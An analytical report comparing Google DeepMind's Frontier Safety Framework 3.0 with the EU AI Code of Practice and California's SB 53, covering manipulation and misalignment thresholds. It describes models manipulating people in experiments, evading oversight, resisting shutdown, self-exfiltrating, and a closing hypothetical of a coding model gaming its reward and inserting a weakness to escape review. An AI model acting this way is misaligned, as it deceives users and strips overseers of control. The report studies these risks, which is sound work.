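# Did Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework follow EU and Californian law?

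## The framework, the two legal regimes and the order of events

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, publishes for its most capable AI models. It covers severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a major cyber attack, and describes how staff test for dangerous abilities and what they do if they find them. Google published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.0 appeared on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the European Union finished a Code of Practice for developers of such models and one week before California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the same subject. Both the Code and SB 53 call for a document of this kind, and several changes in version 3.0 resemble passages in one or both of them. It is hard to establish whether Google made those changes because of the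 law, although the timing suggests a link.

### How the framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) centres on "critical capability levels" (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model, without added safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to the framework, the company sets a CCL by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and then the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so.

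Version 3.0 has three CCLs for misuse, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. Two more concern machine learning research, one for models that substantially speed up AI progress and the other for models that can fully automate a research team's work. Google also describes two levels for models that might undermine human control, but only as illustrations. Google defines the levels in words. A model reaches the cyber CCL, for example, if it gives attackers enough "uplift" (help beyond what they could get without generative AI) to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google does not quantify "severe", so deciding whether a model has reached the CCL takes judgment as well as test scores.

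Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and assesses later versions if they are meaningfully more capable. Its "early warning evaluations" measure how close the model is to a CCL. Google sets an alert threshold short of the CCL, so that it gets a warning before a model can cross the CCL between two assessments. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches a CCL, Google applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse requests and monitoring its use, limit what people can do with it. Google also writes a safety case, an argument that the deployment measures have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and an internal governance body must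 find it adequate before release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0. Google gave the model hacking challenges designed for an experienced cybersecurity professional. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that it had met the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the CCL, and released it while keeping safeguards in place as a precaution.

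A model's classification depends on where Google sets these thresholds, so revising the framework can change the classification even if the model has not changed. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Under version 3.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind describes as better calibrated to real-world harm, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold.

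### What Google announced, and the reasons it gave

Google staff members Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the new version in a blog post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They described a new CCL for harmful manipulation and further protocols for misaligned models that might resist human direction or shutdown. The new version also extended safety case reviews, previously done before external launches, to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. They also reported sharper CCL definitions and a fuller account of risk assessment, including explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable.

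Flynn and colleagues attributed the update to collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from applying earlier versions, and "evolving best practices in frontier AI safety". They mentioned neither the Code nor SB 53, and version 3.0 itself names no law.

This silence is weak evidence either way. Google had already said publicly that it would sign the Code, so it had no secret to keep. Its stated reasons are also broad enough to include a legal motive. "Best practices" could easily include the Code, which defines a best practice as one that providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But a company that had changed its rules purely for scientific reasons might have written the same sentences.

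### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how companies should do this.

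The Code sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, and their statement introducing the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. A company that signs agrees, among other things, to adopt a safety and security framework, to assess four specified risks for every covered model, and to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must still obey the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains that such a company must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information.

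In its post *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google promised to sign the Code but warned that the Code and the AI Act could slow the development of AI in Europe. Kroet (2025) reported on the post on 30 July 2025. Google signed without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

### SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (statute quoted in Kodama and Chen). The framework must cover ten listed items and explain how the developer handles catastrophic risk, which legislators defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious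 injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind.

The law mostly lets a developer decide what its framework promises, but those promises become binding once the framework is published. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. Because the developer must still address every item the law lists, a cautious company might cover them all but use guarded wording to limit the commitments California can enforce.

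### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Google publishes version 1.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google publishes version 2.0 |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the final Code |
| 30 July 2025 | Google announces that it will sign the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for the most capable models take effect |
| 13 September 2025 | California's legislature passes SB 53 |
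| 22 September 2025 | Google publishes version 3.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 enters into force |
| 17 April 2026 | Google publishes version 3.1 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

On the day Google published version 3.0, SB 53 was still a bill awaiting Governor Newsom's signature, so Google had no duty to follow it. The signature was not assured. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, the year before. Google could anticipate the law, but the legislature had passed the bill only nine days earlier, which left little time to rewrite a corporate safety policy. If the bill influenced version 3.0, the influence more likely began before that vote, while legislators were still working on the text.

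Google was under more legal pressure in Europe, though it was not fully compelled to act. The AI Act had bound it for seven weeks. The Code was voluntary, but Google had signed it, and signatories were expected to comply from August 2025. The Commission did not gain the power to enforce until almost a year later. The Code also set no single calendar date for having a framework. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a covered model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. Google published its report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so version 3.0 was in place well ahead of the two-week limit for that model. The timing is consistent with Google preparing for its next release under the Code, but also with Google revising its policy after seven months, as it had previously done after nine.

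Both regimes applied to Google by the time version 3.1 came out. Google added a second, lower set of thresholds called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, raised the security it recommends for the three misuse CCLs, and described its internal governance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still does not discuss either law, but its footnote of background reading now includes a document that rival developer Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. No later version seems to exist. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) found that 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google's list in late September 2026, and the contents pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still refer to tracked levels.

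### What the public can and cannot see

The public may not have the whole framework, which makes it harder to compare with the Code. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish a summarised version, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company need not publish a framework summary if all its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. CSET criticised these terms for sharply limiting outside scrutiny.

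As a result, a gap in the public text does not prove that Google failed to comply. For example, the Code requires a signatory's framework to include estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. Version 3.0 contains no such estimates. Google may not have made them, or it may have given them to the AI Office in a fuller document. Google does not say in version 3.0 whether it submits the same text to the regulator.

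The problem is smaller for California, where the law requires developers to publish the framework itself. However, they may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The duty to publish also did not yet exist when Google wrote version 3.0.

### Three explanations and four tests

If a passage in version 3.0 closely resembles one in the Code, the most obvious explanation is that Google's staff read the Code and wrote the framework to comply with it. This is plausible on its face, since Google had agreed to the whole Code less than two months earlier.

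It is also possible that Google reached the same position through its own research. Flynn and colleagues say the manipulation CCL "builds on and operationalizes" the company's earlier studies. A laboratory that tests its models for dangerous abilities will sometimes find new ones, and a regulator worried about the same models may well draw up a similar list.

The remaining possibility is that the framework and the Code drew on common sources. Version 3.0 of the framework cites a UK government paper on emerging safety processes, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, a METR collection of company policies, and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published policies that shared components such as capability thresholds. Google was the third frontier company to adopt a framework,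 according to an independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The Code's drafters took feedback from providers over several rounds, and Google thanked the EU for the chance to comment. Common sources would make the two texts similar even if neither had copied the other, and Google may also have influenced the Code.

These explanations can overlap. Google may have drawn the content of a change from research but chosen its timing because of the law. Four tests therefore help to determine which explanation accounts for most of each change.

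The simplest test is whether the feature was already in version 2.0. Google published that version five months before the final Code, so the final Code cannot have produced anything in it. Earlier drafting could still have influenced version 2.0, because the drafters had been at work for nine months when the Code came out, so they began around October 2024, before that version. A feature that goes back to version 1.0 is safer evidence of independence from the Code.

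Distinctive wording is stronger evidence of borrowing than a shared topic. Every serious account of AI risk discusses cyber attacks, so finding them in two documents shows very little. A phrase that a legislator coined, or an unusual sequence of steps, is much less likely to appear in both by chance. One such phrase is "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines and version 3.0 uses in its passage on updates. But shared wording alone does not show who borrowed from whom, and standard phrases circulate widely in a field this small.

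Comparing Google's commitments with the legal minimum also gives evidence of its motive. A company drafting for compliance has little reason to exceed the requirement, so a commitment that goes further suggests another motive, while a close match suggests compliance. A shortfall suggests that the law was not the main motive, but this inference is weak for the Code, because the missing material may be in the version that only the AI Office sees.

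Finally, other developers' changes can help identify the cause of Google's. If Google alone made a change, its own research becomes a more likely cause, since OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the same Code. If several signatories made the same change within a few months of July 2025, the law becomes more likely. Similar changes spread over the preceding years would suggest that the Code's drafters wrote down what companies already did. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act still binds it, so it is a less useful comparison than it might seem.

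## Harmful manipulation

Version 3.0 was the first version of the framework to include a CCL for harmful manipulation, the risk that someone causes serious harm by using a persuasive AI model to change what people believe or do. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. Flynn and colleagues trace the CCL to Google's own research, though the overlap with the Code makes it look as if the company added it because European law required it.

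### The CCL beside the Code's definition

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation in point 4 of Appendix 1.4 as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The Code's particular concerns are multi-turn interactions, in which a person and a model each reply several times, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. According to the Code, such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

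Under version 3.0, a model reaches the CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and must reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

| Element | The Code, Appendix 1.4(4) | Google's CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
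| Effect on people | Distorted behaviour or beliefs | Changed beliefs and behaviour |
| High stakes | Describes the people targeted | Describes the setting |
| Repeated interaction | An especially worrying case | Part of the definition |
| Hidden influence | An especially worrying case | Not mentioned |
| Scale | Large populations, or a few powerful people | Harm "at severe scale" |
| Harm named | Democratic processes, fundamental rights | None in particular |

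Google's CCL and the Code match most closely in name, and their other similarities are weaker than they first appear. The Code covers changes in behaviour or beliefs, while Google's wording joins the two with "and", so a model that changed many people's opinions without affecting what they did might not reach the CCL.

Another difference is that Google applies "high-stakes" to situations, while the Code applies it to people, presumably those whose decisions affect many others, such as ministers or central bankers. A retired couple deciding where to put their savings are in a high-stakes situation on most readings, but the Code would cover them only as members of a large population.

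The treatment of conversation matters more in practice. If a political campaign used a model to write a million misleading news stories, and readers never interacted with the model themselves, the Code's definition would cover this because the campaign targets a large population through deception. Google's CCL, read literally, would not, because nobody's beliefs changed through interaction with the model. Google may intend a broader meaning, but the tests it has published so far also centre on conversations.

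### Misuse only, and still exploratory

Google places the CCL under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. The Code is broader, listing both a model's capability to manipulate and its tendency to do so as possible sources of systemic risk. A chatbot that pressured users without being told to would therefore raise a manipulation risk under the Code, but it would not count towards Google's manipulation CCL unless someone exploited it.

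Google also uses the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" in its CCLs for CBRN and cyber attacks. The phrase does not come from the Code, so Google appears to have fitted manipulation into its existing template. That template sets a high threshold for harm. The Code's definition depends on whether a model significantly enhances capabilities for persuasion, deception and targeting, and the definition itself sets no minimum amount of harm.

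Google also labels the CCL "exploratory". It calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and warns that it may change the CCL substantially. It recommends security level 2, the lowest it assigns to any CCL, arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The Code lists the speed at which harm can occur among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. On this criterion, Google's reasoning makes manipulation a weaker candidate for a systemic risk than most.

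Version 3.1, released in April 2026, did not bring the two definitions closer, because Google DeepMind kept the wording of the manipulation CCL and its exploratory label. The new version recommended stronger security, level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, but this change was not specific to manipulation. It also created a tracked capability level for CBRN but not for manipulation. Google had seven months to add the Code's references to large populations or democratic processes and did not, which suggests it was not just working through the Code's text.

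### No counterpart in California

SB 53 gave Google no reason to add this CCL. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents in which a model does one of three things, and manipulation is not among them. The three are giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and evading the control of its developer or user.

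The nearest entry in California's law is theft by false pretences, or tricking people out of their property. That could include a model that ran a large fraud on its own, whereas Google's CCL concerns a model directed by a human. The law's thresholds for casualties and property damage also apply to a single incident, but harm from manipulation is more likely to build up over many conversations, and damage to an election may involve no deaths or property loss. If either EU or Californian law influenced this part of version 3.0, it was EU law.

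### Google DeepMind's research before version 3.0

Google DeepMind was interested in manipulation well before the Code. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), a paper led from the company, lists persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities developers should test for. Two of its co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, later became a chair and a vice-chair of the working groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Google and the Code's drafters may therefore have taken the topic from the same source, which would explain at least their shared interest in manipulation without reference to the law.

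The company then began testing. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison, Catt and colleagues, 2024) examined Google's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas, including persuasion and deception. In some of these tests, people chatted with a model that had a hidden aim, such as getting them to click on a link or accept a false answer. The paper found no strong dangerous capabilities, but reported early warning signs.

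*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) followed a month later and supplied the concepts Google still uses. It distinguishes two kinds of harm. "Process harm" occurs when a model gets around a person's capacity to reason, whatever the person then does. "Outcome harm" is the resulting damage, which can be economic, physical or psychological, or can affect a whole society, for example by degrading its democracy. Google DeepMind based its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro on this paper, and explained that the framework concentrates on outcome harm because the framework deals with capabilities.

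This history is good evidence for the research explanation. Google's staff had named the danger, tried to measure it and worked out how it causes harm before the Code's first draft came out in November 2024. They had also considered damage to democracy before the Code mentioned it. The CCL's reference to interactions with the model could easily come from experiments built around conversations.

### Testing Gemini 3 Pro

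Google first assessed a model under the new CCL in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position.

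The researchers recorded each person's opinion as a number at the start and end of the experiment. They measured behaviour by asking whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. They compared the odds of a change in the two groups. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and the results "did not near alert thresholds". Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. It did not say what score would trigger an alert, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the threshold the results were.

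A second test measured how often the models tried to manipulate, whether or not they succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, both when instructed to persuade and when asked to help a user reach a decision. Google said it saw no evidence that this made the model more effective at manipulation, and promised to keep monitoring it. Because the CCL covers only misuse, Google relied mainly on the test of effectiveness to decide whether the model had reached it. The Code describes the risk more broadly, so a developer applying it would have had more reason to treat the increase as part of the risk itself.

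Outside testers also gave the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects that included extremism and harms to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. These tests were closer to what the Code covers than the CCL is, since the CCL never mentions democracy, but they did not examine whether the model could change anyone's mind.

### The larger study of March 2026

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) extended this work to nine studies, again using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, which gives some idea of what Google means by high-stakes contexts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced the findings for the company.

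Participants first rated their view of a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group then turned over information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges to a model with a hidden goal of moving them towards one position. For some of these participants, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. For the others, they did not tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards, all participants rated their view again and decided whether to support a related action in principle and whether to commit money.

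In these experiments, the model changed both beliefs and behaviour, and it used manipulative techniques when prompted to. The results varied between subjects and differed significantly between countries. Akbulut and colleagues warn that findings from one region may not hold in another, which limits the earlier assessment because all of its participants were in the United Kingdom. They also found that the model was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often, which supports Google's decision to measure frequency and success separately. This does not settle whether a framework should ignore failed attempts, and the researchers argue that trying to manipulate someone is itself a harm.

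Neither study could test the whole CCL. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to volunteers, so they used small donations and similar decisions instead. They measured only whether participants changed their minds or their behaviour, so their successes include people whom the model persuaded with honest arguments. The published experiments therefore inform, but do not decide, two judgments that Google has to make before it can say that a model has reached the CCL: how much of the effect is manipulation, and whether the effect could lead to harm at severe scale.

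### Gemini 4 Argon

Google assessed the manipulation CCL again for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and gave it a lot of attention for a risk that it had still called exploratory in April. The contents pages of Google DeepMind's report on the model list a separate manipulation section of about 15 pages, with parts on threat models, the CCL assessment, elicitation (attempts to draw out the model's full abilities) and independent external testing. The CCL assessment takes up about 11 of those pages, compared with about five for CBRN and two for cyber attacks.

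Google appears to have done less about safeguards. The report's chapter on misuse safeguards has headings for cyber attacks and chemical and biological threats, but none for manipulation. This would make sense if Google judged the model was still well below the CCL, because the framework ties its main deployment safeguards to reaching that level.

### What the research explains

The research explains how Google could write this CCL and begin testing against it so quickly. A company starting from nothing in July 2025 would have struggled to design a study, get ethical approval, recruit 610 people and publish the results by November. Google had probably done much of the preparation before it agreed to sign the Code.

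It explains the timing less well. Phuong and colleagues had tested models for persuasion by March 2024, yet version 1.0 of the framework, published that May, set CCLs only for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google left manipulation out of version 2.0 too, although it already had a method for setting CCLs much like the one it used in version 3.0. Google had relevant research both times and chose not to turn it into a CCL.

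Google may have changed its mind between February and September 2025 because of new evidence. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which AI models persuaded people more effectively than humans who had a financial incentive to succeed. A laboratory that followed this work might well have decided that manipulation now deserved a threshold. But Google's own results give this explanation only limited support. Two months after adding the CCL, it reported that scores had not improved significantly from one model to the next and were far below the alert threshold. A sensible developer sets thresholds before it needs them, but these results do not suggest that the need had suddenly become urgent.

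The final Code changed Google's obligations in that period. The first draft had already listed persuasion and manipulation as a systemic risk in November 2024, and Google left manipulation out of version 2.0 of its framework three months later. But a draft imposed no duties and might still have changed. Once Google had agreed to the final text, it had to assess manipulation for every covered model. It also had to define at least one measurable risk tier for manipulation, because the Code requires such tiers for each of the four specified risks.

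The name also suggests that Google drew on the law, though less strongly. Google's researchers had earlier written about "persuasion and deception" and "persuasive generative AI". Akbulut and colleagues cite "public and regulatory interest" in explaining why they studied harmful manipulation instead, and they discuss both the AI Act and the Code. They treat all manipulation as harmful and use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, so the adjective adds nothing to their definition. It is more useful in a legal text such as the AI Act, whose Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Still, "harmful manipulation" is an ordinary phrase that two groups could choose independently.

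### Applying the four tests

The CCL passes the simplest test for legal influence, because it was absent from version 2.0 and appeared in the first version after the final Code. The test of distinctive wording gives a weaker result. Google used the Code's exact name for the risk and covered several of the same elements, but did not adopt its more unusual expressions, such as "strategic distortion" and "personalised targeting". The research may be why Google left out "personalised targeting", since Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether personalised messages are more persuasive.

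Compared with the legal minimum, the CCL looks like a cautious way of meeting a requirement. Google set a single level, limited it to misuse that causes severe harm, and reserved the right to rewrite it. The definition is narrower than the Code's in almost every respect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google had independently concluded that manipulation was one of the gravest risks from its models. The experiments are better explained by the researchers' own interests. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but it did not require Google to publish its methods or to recruit more than 10,000 people across three countries.

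In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked in its own framework, which is also evidence against a general scientific shift towards thresholds for manipulation.

The Code is the most likely reason that Google added a manipulation CCL in September 2025 rather than earlier or later, and probably the reason for the CCL's name. Most of the CCL's substance came from Google's research, including the focus on conversation and the testing methods. The case for legal influence depends heavily on timing, and it would be seriously weakened if an internal Google draft of the CCL turned out to predate the Code.

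## Loss of control and misalignment

Unlike manipulation, loss of human control over AI models was covered in Google's framework months before the EU finished the Code. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, set two CCLs for "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 kept both levels but renamed the risk, weakened some of the commitments attached to it, and gave the framework's thresholds for AI research a larger role in controlling the risk. Google's announcement of these changes used wording very close to the Code's.

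### The two levels in version 2.0

Both levels concern instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would help to reach a goal. Models do this harmlessly whenever they plan a task, but a model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend might work out that avoiding their oversight would help.

Such a model would need situational awareness and stealth. Google defines situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 if Google cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its working notes.

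For Level 1, Google proposed an automated monitor that checks the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for illicit use of these abilities. Google had no safeguard ready for Level 2 and said it was still researching one.

Version 2.0 also explained how a developer could show that a model was safe enough to deploy. The developer could argue either that the model was incapable of substantially undermining human control, or that the monitor would catch it if it tried. To support the second argument, the developer would run a "control evaluation", in which testers make the model attempt something harmful, or a safe stand-in for it, and see whether the safeguards work. Once neither argument held, Google would treat the model as having reached Level 2.

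### What version 3.0 kept and dropped

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the definitions of both levels almost word for word but changed their heading from "deceptive alignment" to "misalignment". It removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations from this part of the framework, which left Level 2 without its practical test. It also became less confident about monitoring. In February, Google believed an automated monitor was "an effective mitigation" for Level 1. In September, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation" and said it "may" apply a monitor in high-stakes internal deployments.

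Google also reduced the levels' status. It described the whole misalignment section as "illustrative only", set no criteria for accepting the risk, and left misalignment off its list of established risk domains.

These changes don't fit well with the view that Google was simply writing to satisfy the Code. By September, Google had agreed to assess every covered model for loss of control, yet it had just made its only explicit thresholds for that risk less firm. Google explained that the approach was at an early stage. But the approach was at least as new in February, when Google called it "initial" and still attached a definite safeguard to Level 1.

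Legal caution might explain the change better. Once regulators can hold a company to its published framework, the company has a reason to present an immature method as an illustration rather than a promise. If Google reasoned this way, the law influenced version 3.0 by making the company commit to less. Google has published nothing that confirms this, and researchers might have made the same edits if they had lost confidence in the method.

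### Direct, modify or shut down

Google's announcement matches the Code's wording most closely. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had expanded the framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" the models' operations. The European Commission's text of the Code uses the same three verbs, in the same order, to define loss of control in point 2 of Appendix 1.4.

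| Text | How it describes the risk |
|---|---|
| Version 2.0, February 2025 | AI systems that "purposefully undermine human control" |
| The Code, July 2025 | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| SB 53, passed September 2025 | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Google's announcement, 22 September 2025 | Models that interfere with "operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations" |
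| Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | AI agents that "can become difficult to control" |

This sentence was very probably in the original post, although Google edited the announcement on 17 April 2026 to add a passage about version 3.1. Longterm Wiki's *Google DeepMind* entry on the post includes a copy from 20 March 2026 that already contains the sentence. Two news reports from the day of publication describe the same idea. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described a model that might try to stop humans from shutting it down or modifying it, and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation and shutdown* (2025) mentioned systems that could resist modification or shutdown. Neither report quotes all three verbs, so they do not prove the exact wording.

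The match is unlikely to be chance. AI safety researchers have long worried about models that resist being modified or shut down, so those two verbs could easily appear in both texts. It is harder to explain why both put "direct" before them. Google had agreed to the Code less than two months earlier, and someone preparing the announcement had probably read its definition. A shared earlier source is also possible.

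However, the sentence does not appear in the framework. Version 3.0 instead refers to "undermining human control", a phrase Google was already using in February. The Code therefore seems to have influenced how Google described its update more than it influenced the rules. The description still mattered, because both news reports put shutdown in their headlines, and readers could easily have thought Google had written a new rule about it.

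The Code's definition is also broader than Google's. Google's covers only a misaligned model that interferes with its operators. The Code's covers any case where humans could lose the ability to control a model reliably, and it lists misalignment as one of several possible causes.

### California's version of the risk

SB 53 also covers loss of control, though it does not cover manipulation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the statute's phrase about evading control. The same phrase appears in a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, so Google could have read it before the legislature's final vote.

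There is little sign that California's bill influenced version 3.0. Google's misalignment section did not use the law's word "evading" or mention users losing control. The law counts a model's escape from its developer's control only if this could contribute to harm above the law's thresholds, whereas Google's levels depend on what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone can foresee a particular disaster. Google had also set those levels seven months before California's legislature passed the bill.

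### AI research as a route to losing control

Google made the misalignment levels illustrative, but version 3.0's two CCLs for machine learning research and development also bear on loss of control. They trigger safeguards in the same way as the CCLs for misuse.

A model reaches the acceleration CCL if Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation CCL if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, both above the level 2 it recommends for misuse.

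In version 2.0, Google set similar thresholds but treated them as a form of misuse. Its main concern was that someone might use such a model to build other powerful models unsafely, or to spread them. In version 3.0, Google gave AI research its own category and added that these abilities may indicate "a heightened ability to undermine human control of models". It also pointed out that companies have an incentive to deploy such a useful model more widely, which increases the risk.

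The danger comes partly from the work the model would do. If a developer uses a misaligned model to write training code, run experiments and check the results for its successor, the model can interfere with all of this work, and the staff may depend on it too heavily to notice. Flynn and colleagues similarly refer to a model's "potential for undirected action" and to the likely use of such models in developing and deploying AI.

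The safeguards Google added for AI research include limiting what a model can do, auditing its work and training it to be aligned. Google also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use, and said its security measures protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", meaning copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, published two months later, supports this reading of the framework. Under AI research, it lists the threat that a capable but untrusted assistant "could subtly subvert development". It also calls the work on the instrumental reasoning levels less mature than the "ML R&D-focused approach" to misalignment. Google therefore regarded the research CCLs as its more developed defence against misaligned models, though it had named them after a different risk. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of these levels.

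The Code makes the same connection more directly in its definition of loss of control, where it lists "self-improvement" and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as possible sources of the risk, alongside misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking. Elsewhere, the Code lists the abilities to automate AI research and to evade human oversight as potential sources of systemic risk.

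This link would have helped Google comply. The Code requires at least one measurable risk tier for loss of control, and two levels that Google itself calls illustrative would be weak candidates. The research CCLs could fill the gap, but only if Google explained how they relate to human control, which it did in version 3.0 but not clearly in version 2.0.

Version 3.0 matches the Code only partly, because a model might be good at deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers without being able to replace a team of AI researchers. The Code would treat this as a possible loss of control. Under version 3.0, such a model might reach an illustrative level, but it would not reach a CCL that required Google to act. Google may have given the AI Office a fuller account, but a company working through Appendix 1.4 line by line would probably have covered self-replication more fully in public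 as well.

### The research published in April 2025

Google's researchers had described these risks in much more detail five months before version 3.0. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Four Flynn and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the September announcement, also co-wrote the paper.

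Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which a person intends the harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" broadly. Their examples of misalignment include models that tell users what they want to hear, unfairly reject loan applications from minority groups, deceive their developers, or escape their developers' control. Deceptive alignment is only one kind of misalignment, though it is the one that concerns them most.

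In one example of how loss of control could arise, a company trains a model to write software and rewards it according to how many of its changes go into use. The model learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. After it has performed well for a while, the company gives it more freedom and checks its work less. The model then inserts a weakness that lets it release later changes without review.

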